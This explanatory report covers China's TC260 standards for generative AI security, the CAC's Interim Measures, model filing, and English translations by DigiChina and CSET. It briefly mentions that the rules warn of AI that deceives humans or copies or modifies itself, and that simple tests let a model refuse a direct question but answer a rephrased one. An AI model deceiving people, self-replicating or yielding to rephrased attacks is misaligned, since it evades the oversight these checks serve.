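# Graham Webster and DigiChina on China's TC260 standards for generative AI security

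## What are DigiChina and TC260, and who translated which rules?

China regulates generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, through binding rules and more detailed technical standards. The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), in force since 15 August 2023. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content. A standards committee known as TC260 sets the technical details, such as how a company should check the data its model learns from. In February 2024 TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003 (the 2024 Basic Requirements). A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

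Readers of English often rely on one of three translators for these Chinese texts: DigiChina, a project at Stanford University; China Law Translate, a website that translates Chinese legislation; and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. DigiChina translated the first draft of the rule, and CSET translated TC260's security requirements.

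### Graham Webster's project

Graham Webster is a research scholar at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) and editor-in-chief of DigiChina, according to his CISAC staff profile, *Graham Webster*. He reported on the Chinese internet from Beijing for CNET News, and from 2012 to 2017 he ran unofficial US–China dialogues at Yale Law School. He then helped found DigiChina at New America, a Washington think tank, and brought it to Stanford in 2019. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, he names Rogier Creemers of Leiden University as another co-founder.

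DigiChina describes its purpose as understanding Chinese technology policy "through direct engagement with primary sources", and it often translates whole documents. On 11 April 2023, the CAC released a draft of its generative AI rules for public comment (the draft Measures). *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is DigiChina's translation of all 21 articles. The page names its four translators and Webster as editor, and acknowledges a competing version by China Law Translate. Notes in square brackets explain official phrases, for instance that the "state cyberspace and information department" is the CAC. The Chinese text appears underneath, so readers can check the translation.

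DigiChina also publishes short analyses. The archive of its newsletter, the DigiChina Update, includes a piece by Webster from April 2023 on the American chipmaker Micron and China's cybersecurity reviews, and one from February 2025 on China's new AI safety institute. DigiChina also runs forums, in which invited specialists each write a short signed comment on the same event. One forum, *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, gathered comments on the draft Measures. Webster wrote only the two-paragraph introduction, which summarized the draft and set the questions. The other contributors made the forecasts.

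### The committee behind the standards

TC260 is the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. It dates from 15 April 2002, according to *全国信息安全标准化技术委员会 (National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee) (TC260)*, a database entry from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Generative AI is a small part of the committee's work. *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026), a list from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, also includes standards on encryption, cloud computing and cross-border transfers of personal data.

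TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), which is responsible for national standards policy. *PRC Standards System*, an overview from StandardsPortal, explains that the SAC consists of two departments of the State Administration for Market Regulation. On paper, TC260 is therefore under the market regulator, and the CAC is not above it in the hierarchy.

CAC officials have still had prominent roles at TC260. One of the CAC's vice ministers presided over the first meeting of TC260's second committee, and its head at the time, Lu Wei, gave a keynote speech, according to USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation*, a notice from an office that represents American technology companies in Beijing. USITO's *TC260 Internal Working Group Conference Held in Qingdao* identifies Zhao Zeliang as a vice chairman of TC260 who was also the CAC's chief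 engineer and the head of its cybersecurity bureau. The agenda that SESEC (2026) published for the committee's plenary on 31 March 2026 lists Wang Jingtao, a CAC deputy director, among the opening speakers. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, describes TC260 as a committee under the CAC, which is formally incorrect but understandable given these ties. Shared officials and keynote speeches are good evidence that the two bodies are close at the top, but weaker evidence about who settles the wording of a given standard.

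Some of the companies that have to meet the requirements also helped to write them. The preface to the 2024 Basic Requirements, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists a state standards institute and the national computer emergency response team first among the drafters, then universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI. The list for the 2025 national standard, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), adds DeepSeek, Lenovo and others.

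TC260 has changed its name, which causes some confusion. It used to be the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee and is now the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee, a change of one term in Chinese. The first draft of the Basic Requirements, which CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) dates to 11 October 2023, has the old name, and the final text of 29 February 2024 has the new one. English sources have been slow to adopt the new name. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, uses the old name for an action the committee took in October 2024.

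### Measures, standards and guides

Chinese rules on AI come in several kinds of document, and their legal force differs a great deal.

"Measures" are legally binding regulations. Government departments issue them and can punish anyone covered by them who does not comply. A mandatory national standard, marked GB (for *guobiao*, "national standard"), is also legally binding. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), a consultancy's guide, gives the example of GB 45438-2025, which specifies how to label AI-generated content and took effect on 1 September 2025.

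A recommended national standard has the prefix GB/T. It goes through the national system and bears the SAC's name, but it is not binding by itself. *PRC Standards System* mentions penalties only for breaches of mandatory standards. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard on generative AI services, is a recommended standard.

TC260 also publishes texts on its own authority. The 2024 Basic Requirements are a committee "technical document" and have no GB number. CSET describes them as a text meant to inform a later national standard, and the committee used them that way. Practice guides are even less formal. They explain laws, standards and current problems, and some are written for the general public. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes one that advises individual users to get AI services through legitimate channels and to remember that the output may be false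 or biased.

### What the Interim Measures require

Of the texts on generative AI services discussed so far, only the Interim Measures are binding in their own right. The CAC approved them at an internal meeting on 23 May 2023, less than two weeks after public comment on the draft closed. According to the order of promulgation in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), six other bodies agreed to them: the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The order is dated 10 July 2023.

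The rules cover anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. AGORA's English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), copied from China Law Translate, defines "provider" to include those who offer the service through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software use a model. The rules don't cover a university or company that builds or uses a model without offering it to the mainland public. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other authorities take "technical measures" against it.

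Providers bear responsibility as producers of the content. They must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", keep out prohibited material such as incitement to subvert the state, and take steps against discrimination. Their training data must come from lawful sources, and using personal information requires consent or another legal ground. They must also label generated images and video and handle complaints. A provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. Penalties come mainly from older statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes don't apply, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

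Article 17 adds a heavier duty for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could influence what many people think or do. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator by registering them and submitting documents. For the assessment, the article refers only to "relevant state provisions". SESEC describes TC260's 2024 Basic Requirements as a supporting document that gives the Article 17 assessment a clear standard.

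### The translation record

DigiChina's newsletter carried the draft Measures in English on 12 April 2023, a day after the CAC released them. The usual English text of the final rules is China Law Translate's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) (Translation)* (2023). A copy in Longterm Wiki's *Generative AI Interim Measures* is dated 13 July 2023. CSET translated the TC260 texts, including *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, the intermediate step between the 2024 document and the 2025 standard. The dates below for the two 2024 texts come from CSET's (2025) overview of its own translations.

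| Chinese text | Date of the Chinese text | English version | Date of the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Measures | 11 April 2023 | Huang and colleagues, for DigiChina | 12 April 2023 |
| Interim Measures | 10 July 2023 | China Law Translate | 13 July 2023 |
| Draft of the Basic Requirements | 11 October 2023 | CSET | 8 November 2023 |
| 2024 Basic Requirements | 29 February 2024 | CSET | 4 April 2024 |
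| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | CSET | 5 December 2024 |
| 2025 national standard | issued 25 April 2025, online 30 June 2025 | CSET | 28 May 2026 |

CSET took about five weeks to translate the 2024 Basic Requirements, but its English version of the 2025 standard appeared almost seven months after the standard took effect. Part of the delay began in China, where the text was posted two months after the standard was issued. In December 2025, CSET complained that the standards body often held back full texts for months. CSET had still not seen the final text of two companion standards, on data annotation and on training data, that China had issued in April.

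Neither Webster nor DigiChina has a known position on TC260's 2024 Basic Requirements. DigiChina's newsletter archive, in a copy from November 2025, lists no item on that document, TC260 or even the Interim Measures. The subjects it lists for the relevant period are a scholarly proposal for an AI law, cross-border data, the AI safety institute and a speech by Xi Jinping. DigiChina did translate an earlier TC260 standard, on personal information. Tech Policy Press' *Graham Webster* notes that Webster also writes his own newsletter, Here It Comes, but no comment by him on the Basic Requirements has come to light there or elsewhere. A newsletter archive is not a full catalogue, so a passing remark may exist. DigiChina and CSET do overlap through Helen Toner, one of the four translators of the draft Measures, who worked at CSET at the time.

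DigiChina's translation also differs in substance from current law, because it translates a draft that the CAC later changed. Article 2 of the draft covers research and development, and Article 6 requires a security assessment before any generative AI product serves the public. The final rules exempt research that does not reach the public and require the assessment only for the services described in Article 17.

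### Safety or security?

The Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", appears in the title of every TC260 text in the table. The committee's own English title for the 2024 document is "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET mostly uses "safety", explaining in a note that it sees the text as dealing more with accidents and unforeseen problems (safety) than with deliberate abuse or sabotage (security).

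The reasoning is fair, but neither "safety" nor "security" fits very well. CSET itself says the 2024 draft national standard was primarily about keeping AI systems from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Much of the text concerns political content, copyright and personal data, whereas English readers may expect "AI safety" to refer to models that escape human control and "security" to refer to hackers.

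English usage is also inconsistent. TC260 chose "safety" for the English name of its 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework. DigiChina's translation of the draft Measures refers to providers offering "secure, stable and sustained services", while China Law Translate's version of the nearly identical clause in the Interim Measures uses "safe, stable, and sustained services". CSET's translation of the 2025 standard cites the two companion standards in the same sentence as "Safety Specifications" and "Security Specifications", though both Chinese titles end in *anquan guifan*.

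Whether to translate *anquan* as "security" or "safety" is usually a matter of taste, but the choice can mislead readers when the word names a legal procedure. The "security assessment" in Article 17 of the Interim Measures and the "safety assessment" in CSET's translation of the 2024 Basic Requirements are both *anquan pinggu* in Chinese. In English they look like two separate assessments a company must pass, but the 2024 document sets out how to carry out the assessment that the regulation requires.

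## What do the basic security requirements ask of a company?

A company preparing for the assessment under Article 17 of the Interim Measures has to examine its training data, its model and the safeguards around the running service. The 2024 Basic Requirements cover each of these in order and then set numerical tests. The current text, the 2025 national standard, keeps nearly all of the 2024 numbers but moves most of them into an appendix of reference methods.

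### The 31 risks

Both texts rely on a list of 31 risks in five categories, which CSET translates in full. Eight risks involve content that violates "socialist core values". These include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the image of the state and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism, violence or pornography and spreading false and harmful information. Nine risks concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets and unfair competition. Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and the use of someone's likeness. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply only to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information or automatic control.

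Bias, privacy and copyright are common concerns in other countries too, but the political items are more particular to China and get some of the strictest treatment. Companies must build keyword lists for only the first two categories, with twice as many keywords required for each risk in the first. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, concludes that political censorship is the bottom line. The numbers mostly support that reading, though the first category also covers terrorism and pornography, and discrimination gets as many test questions per risk as political content does.

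The 2024 document also told providers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, though it included no tests for them. These dangers were AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and AI that people could use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

### Training data

Before collecting any data, a company must assess each source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not collect from that source. After collection, it must check the material again, and it must not train on the material if it exceeds the same 5% limit. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four categories.

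A company must use several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. If it uses foreign data, it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the requirements don't specify a ratio.

The company also has to show where its data came from:

- For open datasets, it needs a license or other authorization.
- For data it collected itself, it needs collection records. It must respect websites that tell automated collection programs to stay out.
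- For purchased data, it needs a contract and the seller's commitments on source, quality and security, with evidence.
- For what users type into the service, it needs records of their authorization.

The company then has to filter illegal and unhealthy content out of all its data using keywords, human spot checks and classification models, which are programs that sort content into categories.

On copyright, the 2024 document requires a company to put a named person in charge and look for the main infringement risks before training. The company can't train on any infringing material it finds. It must also open a complaints channel and warn users about the copyright risks of generated content. The document recommends, but doesn't require, publishing a summary of the copyright-related parts of the training data.

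To use personal information, a company needs the consent of the people concerned or another legal ground, as under the Interim Measures. If the information is sensitive, the consent must be separate. CSET's English translation of the 2025 standard can mislead because its main text tells companies to obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances set by law. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), uses *huozhe*, "or".

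The last part of the data work is annotation, in which people or software add labels or other information to examples so that a model can learn from them. The text separates functional annotation, which teaches the model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to avoid risky output. Companies must train and examine their annotators, and nobody may review their own work on a task. A reviewer must approve every safety annotation. Spot checks are enough for functional annotation, but if one reveals illegal content, the company must discard the whole batch.

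### The model and the running service

During training, the company must treat the safety of the output as one of its main measures of quality. It must also take technical steps to make answers more accurate, which the text describes as closer to scientific common knowledge and "mainstream perception". Under the 2024 document, a company that builds its service on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks) must choose one already filed with the regulator.

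Once the service is running, the company has to screen what users type. Under the 2024 document, it must take measures such as suspending service when a user enters illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and it must answer all others normally. The company needs enough staff to monitor the service, follow national policy and study complaints.

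Other duties protect users more directly. If a company trains on what users type, it must let them turn this off, with the option no more than four clicks from the main screen. The company must also disclose the service's limitations and the personal information it collects. If the service is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to set limits against overuse; otherwise, the company must keep minors out.

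A company has to repeat the assessment after an important update to the model. Bit Wise points out that the text gives little idea of what counts as important. This leaves companies that often release new versions a lot of room for interpretation.

### Keyword lists, question banks and pass rates

A company first builds its own test materials for the assessment. The keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the first category and at least 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company can distribute the other 7,500 as it likes. It should update the library at least weekly.

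The company also needs three banks of questions, which it should update at least monthly:

- The output bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two categories and 20 for each of the others.
- The bank of questions to refuse has at least 500, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories.
- The bank of questions to answer also has at least 500. It covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each.

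The company then draws random samples and compares the results with fixed limits, which are the same in the 2024 and 2025 texts. "Clean" in the table means free of all 31 risks.

| Test | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% clean |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
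| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

The 2024 document requires two software checks of the answers, one with keywords and one with a classification model. The 2025 standard combines them but requires separate samples of training data for text, images and every other type. A company may collect data from a source with exactly 5% bad content, but a dataset made only of such sources would fail the 96% test unless the company filtered it first.

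Some of these numbers are only recommendations. CSET's translation of the 2024 document uses "should" for the total sizes of the keyword library, the output bank and the bank of questions to answer, and the document's definition of "should" says that such provisions don't affect the overall result. A company with 8,000 keywords could in principle still meet the requirements in full. The translation uses "shall" for the sample sizes, the pass rates and the 500-question minimum for the bank of questions to refuse.

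In practice, regulators have often wanted more than the written minimums. Bit Wise reports that the technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 output questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. A July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gives figures of 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test for safe answers and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should decline.

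The tests are also fairly simple. Bit Wise notes that the tests in the May 2024 draft use plain questions and answers and don't require anyone to try to trick the model. A model could refuse a direct question, answer the same question when a user rephrases it, and still pass. The 2025 standard goes a little further by suggesting, as one possible measure, a bank of questions known to make the model produce risky output, which the company can use to improve and retest the model.

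### A worked assessment

Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot that works only with Chinese text. Its testers ask the model 1,000 questions from the output bank and find 940 clean answers, or 94%. In a software check on another 1,000 questions, 955 answers (95.5%) are clean. Both results are above the 90% minimum.

The model also passes the first refusal test, refusing 291 (97%) of the 300 questions it must refuse. But it fails the second because it refuses 24 (8%) of the 300 questions it must answer, perhaps harmless ones about a dynasty, a religious festival or how the national legislature works. The limit is 5%, or 15 questions.

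Under the 2025 standard, the model fails the item on output safety. According to CSET's translation, the result is compliant only if the company obtains every expected result, so the good scores elsewhere can't make up for the bad one. Under the 2024 document, the company would mark the provision on answering questions as "does not conform", explain what it had tried and describe how it planned to fix the problem. It would conclude overall that it "partially" met the requirements. Neither text specifies what the regulator should do with such a report.

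The company could loosen its filters, but its model might then fail the other test. If the model refused only 12 of the legitimate questions (4%) but also only 283 of the questions it must refuse (94.3%), it would fall short of the 285 refusals that test requires. A company therefore has to teach its model which questions about Chinese politics have an acceptable answer, and what that answer is, rather than just making it avoid them all.

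With samples this small, chance also affects the result. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of legitimate questions overall would still meet the 5% limit in a little over a quarter of random samples of 300. Neither text limits how often a company may repeat the test.

Companies usually run these tests themselves. The 2024 document lets them hire an outside assessor, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none had. If a company does the assessment in-house, the document requires signatures from its legal representative, the person responsible for the overall assessment and the person responsible for the legal part. One person may sign in two of these roles.

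### Four versions of the text

The text went through four versions in about a year and a half, and the numerical tests changed less than the clauses around them.

| Provision | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft standard | 2025 national standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain assessment | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ban on unfiled foundation models | for research and development | for services | no | no |
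| Warning about long-term risks | no | yes | no | no |
| Suspending users | no rule | after 3 bad inputs in a row or 5 in a day | company sets the number | company sets the number |
| Numerical pass rates | main text | main text | reference appendix | reference appendix, with the 90% output rate also in the main text |

The October 2023 draft was stricter in several places. In CSET's translation, it required a blacklist of bad data sources, daily limits on minors' conversations, and error-free answers. It also required written consent, or another legal ground, for using biometric data such as faces. The February 2024 document replaced the blacklist with the two 5% checks and required only technical measures to reduce errors.

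The draft had also required companies to agree with users on whether their input could be used for training. The final document dropped that clause but kept the option to turn off this use. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a newsletter analysis, describes this as a lighter burden, though the relief is small because companies still need records showing that users authorized the use.

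CSET highlights the supply chain clause as a notable addition in February 2024. The clause required companies to assess the chips, software, tools and computing power behind their systems, focusing on whether supply was continuous and stable. The document also recommended chips that support secure boot, which checks that a machine starts only with trusted software. Unlike most of the document, which covers what a model might produce, the clause dealt with whether a company could keep its system running if a supplier cut it off. It appears in CSET's translation of the May 2024 draft but not in the 2025 standard. CSET doesn't explain the removal in its notes on the final text.

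The rule on foundation models caused more argument. In early 2024, Geopolitechs warned that it could hurt Chinese startups that relied on Llama 2, an American open-source model. When the May draft left the rule out, Geopolitechs (2024), in *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, called this a clear policy shift and wrote that companies were now free to adapt models like Llama 3. That may overstate the change, because according to Bit Wise, some Chinese lawyers had believed that a company could already get approval under the old rule if it had trained the foreign model further by enough.

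TC260 also planned to pilot the draft standard. According to SESEC's *China’s Latest Progress on National Standards for Generative AI Security*, companies would assess themselves with help from a technical support group, to find practical problems before later revisions.

The biggest change in the 2025 standard is that it gives more guidance. For each item, its appendix gives a method, an expected result and a rule for judging compliance. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports, so a company can't test only in Chinese if its model also answers in English. New provisions require regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses planted in a model. New rules for models that run on a user's own device require the device to have a security module that screens output and keeps logs.

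The guidance on personal information is much more detailed than before. An assessor samples at least 1,000 items, or 10%, of the data known to contain personal information, and checks each for consent or another legal ground. The assessor also draws at least 4,000 items from all the training data and checks them for personal information. The same checks apply separately to sensitive personal information. A company fails if even one item lacks a legal basis, whereas the requirements allow up to 4% for harmful content.

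For copyright, the assessor interviews the person in charge, enters test questions to see how the service handles infringement, and checks that the service displays a complaints channel. The company must also have logs showing that it has updated its copyright strategy in response to national policy and outside complaints. The assessor also checks licenses for at least 10% of the open datasets and contracts for at least 10% of the data purchases. CSET summarizes the new material as procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission. This overstates both points, because personal information can have a legal basis other than consent, and none of the copyright checks involves sampling the training data for protected works. The main text now simply forbids infringement. It no longer includes the 2024 duty to look for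 infringement risks before training, or the recommendation to publish a summary of the copyright-related data.

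## How does a voluntary standard come to bind companies?

The Interim Measures require many providers to assess the security of their services, but contain no test for what counts as secure. TC260's standards supply the tests. A company can depart from a recommended standard without breaking the law, but it still has to satisfy the CAC, and TC260 wrote the standards partly for the CAC to use.

### The gap in Article 17

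Article 17 requires the assessment and filing only from services that could influence public opinion, and the rest of the Measures gives their providers little guidance on what counts as a good result. In AGORA's text, providers must take "effective measures" to counter discrimination and improve their training data, but the text doesn't specify how effective those measures must be. Article 16 directs government departments to write more detailed rules or guidelines later for different types and grades of service. Article 19 requires providers to explain to inspectors the sources and types of their training data, their annotation rules and how their algorithms work.

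The 2024 Basic Requirements fill this gap. Companies can use the document to assess themselves, and the regulator can use it as "a reference for judging the safety levels" of services, in CSET's translation. Under its general provisions, a company that files should assess itself by the document's methods and submit the report.

The document describes its contents as requirements that providers "must follow", but the sentence about filing is less strict because it uses "should", the document's word for a recommendation. A company may also depart from a provision if it explains its alternative in detail and proves that the alternative is equally effective.

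The 2025 national standard ranks higher, but some of its language is softer. The English text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is aimed mainly at the same influential services as Article 17 and is meant to support "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation". It no longer has the chapter instructing companies to submit a report. The list of 31 risks, a normative appendix in 2024, is now "for reference", as are the assessment methods. The softer language probably makes little difference to companies, because the duty to assess and file comes from Article 17 either way.

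### What a company submits

The best public account of the filing is by Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers had guided AI companies through the process, though they sometimes contradicted each other and described procedures that kept changing. The usual steps were:

1. The company registers its algorithm in a registry that dates from 2022. The registry was designed for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose items for a news feed, and this step is largely a formality.
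2. If the product generates content for the public, a second and much harder procedure follows, which lawyers call the large model filing.
3. The company submits a self-assessment report, its user agreement, its annotation rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
4. It creates test accounts so that the authorities can try the model before launch.
5. If the CAC is not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and the authorities test it again.

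The TC260 text matters most in the third step, because it explains how to prepare the annotation rules, keywords and test questions. *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a repost of reporting by *Wired*, says developers must show in their submissions how their products avoid 31 categories of risk. TC260's list has the same number of categories, which is another sign of the text's influence.

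Much less is known about how the authorities run their own tests. Bit Wise found no official description, though everyone interviewed agreed that the tests focused on content. Some lawyers thought the CAC had hired outside agencies to run them. Some sources said the CAC's provincial offices ran tests, while others said they only forwarded documents to Beijing. Nobody outside the process can therefore confirm that the CAC uses TC260's pass rates in its own tests.

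Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a license. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that, according to lawyers, many companies now only have to register their assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's own findings fit Sheehan's view better, since the authorities can test a public chatbot before launch and keep it offline. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again, though the company still can't launch in the meantime.

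The published numbers don't settle the question because the CAC doesn't report unsuccessful attempts to file, so nobody can calculate a pass rate. The CAC had announced 190 successful filings by August 2024. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the total reached 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 added that year. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that only about 45% of China's 305 models had filed successfully, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

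The process may also have become easier for some companies. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering limiting full review to riskier models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce costs for companies. MLex reports that local regulators had registered 435 applications or functions by the end of 2025, a category that covers products that call an already filed model.

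### Which standards support which articles

The Basic Requirements are one of several standards that turn the Interim Measures into specific tasks. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) matched the Measures' main articles to standards, several of which were still drafts. The table adds the standard numbers of the drafts China has since issued.

| Article of the Interim Measures | Duty | Supporting standard | Status |
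|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Use lawful, good-quality training data | Security of pre-training and fine-tuning data (GB/T 45652) | recommended |
| 8 | Set clear annotation rules | Security of data annotation (GB/T 45674), plus a general standard on annotation procedures | recommended |
| 12 | Label generated content | Labeling methods (GB 45438-2025) | mandatory |
| 17 | Carry out a security assessment | Two standards, on machine learning algorithms and on online services that can influence opinion | recommended |
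| 17 | File algorithms | Basic security requirements (GB/T 45654-2025) | recommended |

The division is less neat in practice. SESEC's table lists the basic security requirements under filing, but SESEC earlier described the 2024 version as the standard for the assessment. The requirements serve both purposes because the assessment report is part of the filing. They also cover training data and annotation, and the 2025 text refers readers to GB/T 45652 and GB/T 45674 when those subjects are the focus.

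SESEC said the standards supporting the Measures were "highly likely" to become mandatory. So far this hasn't formally happened. The labeling standard is mandatory, but SESEC had already listed it that way, and the 2025 standards on data, annotation and basic security were all issued as recommended standards. The prediction looks more accurate if "mandatory" means that regulators expect companies to comply.

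### The precedent in privacy law

TC260 had already written an influential recommended standard, the Personal Information Security Specification, which took effect in May 2018 and gave detailed guidelines on collecting, using and sharing personal data. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) called it the "effective centerpiece" of China's emerging data rules, even though the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 had more authority. The standard applied to companies handling data and to the authorities supervising them, much as the generative AI texts do now.

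Sacks, Shi and Triolo (2018), in *Public Security Ministry Aligns With Chinese Data Protection Regime in Draft Rules*, a foreword to another DigiChina translation, noted that the Specification was not technically binding but that the government had already used it as a reference in enforcement actions. The Ministry of Public Security had also listed it as an "indispensable" reference in its own draft guidelines. Sacks and colleagues placed TC260 under the CAC, which isn't its formal position, and argued that the committee drew legitimacy from the CAC's role in coordinating other agencies. That would help explain why a voluntary standard had so much influence.

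TC260 soon revised the Specification. In a draft of 30 January 2019, it proposed to stop companies from bundling services to force users to agree to data collection, and to let users opt out of personalized news feeds and search results. According to DigiChina, the drafters wanted to close loopholes that they thought allowed companies to collect too much data. The revised version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Information security technology* (2020), came out on 6 March 2020 and took effect on 1 October. In a note dated 2 January 2021 and signed "GW", presumably Graham Webster, DigiChina warned readers of its translation that the original text was out of date.

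China then passed a full privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, and the Specification stayed relevant as a guide to the new law. *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* (Li and Zhou, 2026) describes it as nonbinding but widely used by businesses and regulators as a benchmark for complying with the statute. Conventus Law goes further and writes that enforcement has "closely tracked" the standard. Both are lawyers' assessments, and neither gives a count of cases.

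The rules on consent show how the standard and the law work together. The 2018 Specification listed 11 situations in which a company didn't need consent to collect personal data, such as when it needed the data to sign or perform a contract at the person's request. Li and Zhou explain that the statute also has an exception for contracts but gives no further guidance on its scope. In June 2026 TC260 published draft amendments with a new chapter on legal grounds for collecting data and an appendix of example scenarios. Conventus Law says the draft would narrow the contract exception, with consequences for marketing. If TC260 adopts the draft, a company that relies on the exception could consult a recommended standard, but a court or regulator would still have to apply the statute.

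Public comment on the amendments closed on 16 August 2026. Li and Zhou date the draft to 17 June. One Conventus Law article gives the same date, and another gives 1 June.

The precedent supports the idea that regulators take TC260's recommended standards seriously, but the two cases differ. The privacy standard came before the main privacy statute and helped fill the gap until then. The generative AI standard came after the Interim Measures, and companies use it in a filing that the CAC can delay. The CAC therefore has leverage before a new chatbot has any users, whereas a privacy regulator often learns of a problem only after a company has collected the data.

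### A standard that is binding by law

Companies have to follow the labeling standard, GB 45438-2025, whether or not they need to file anything. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with labeling measures from the CAC and three other bodies. Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an article for the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes it as China's first mandatory national standard on AI.

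The measures establish who must label what, and the standard gives technical details such as the size of a visible label and how to store a hidden one in a file's metadata. All AI-generated content must carry a hidden label, and content that might confuse or mislead the public must also carry a visible one. Chinese officials see the combination as a model. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarizes a February 2026 article in which Yu Yonghe, a CAC bureau head, describes how the measures, the mandatory standard and practical guidelines work together.

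A plausible technical reason for making this standard mandatory is that a hidden label is useful only if the company that writes it and the platform that reads it use the same format. By contrast, the CAC can judge chatbots one at a time.

Compliance with the mandatory standard is still incomplete, however. In early June 2026 Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, a social media platform. A screenshot can remove the hidden label. Platforms also wrongly flag human work as AI-generated, and no binding standard sets how accurate their detection must be. TC260's recommended standard may have more effect on chatbots than the mandatory one has on videos, because the CAC can examine several hundred services before launch but not the more than 130 million videos that Qian estimates people in China upload every day.

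TC260 is working on more standards. In December 2024, SESEC counted 43 current and planned projects in TC260's AI security program, covering subjects such as supply chains and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. TC260 was also drafting requirements for services that write computer code. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that AI companion services that imitate humans must now also undergo the security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users.

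### What regulators have enforced

In September 2026 the CAC published several enforcement cases, two of which involved generative AI companies that had skipped the security assessment. HexCode's newsletter summary *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) describes both.

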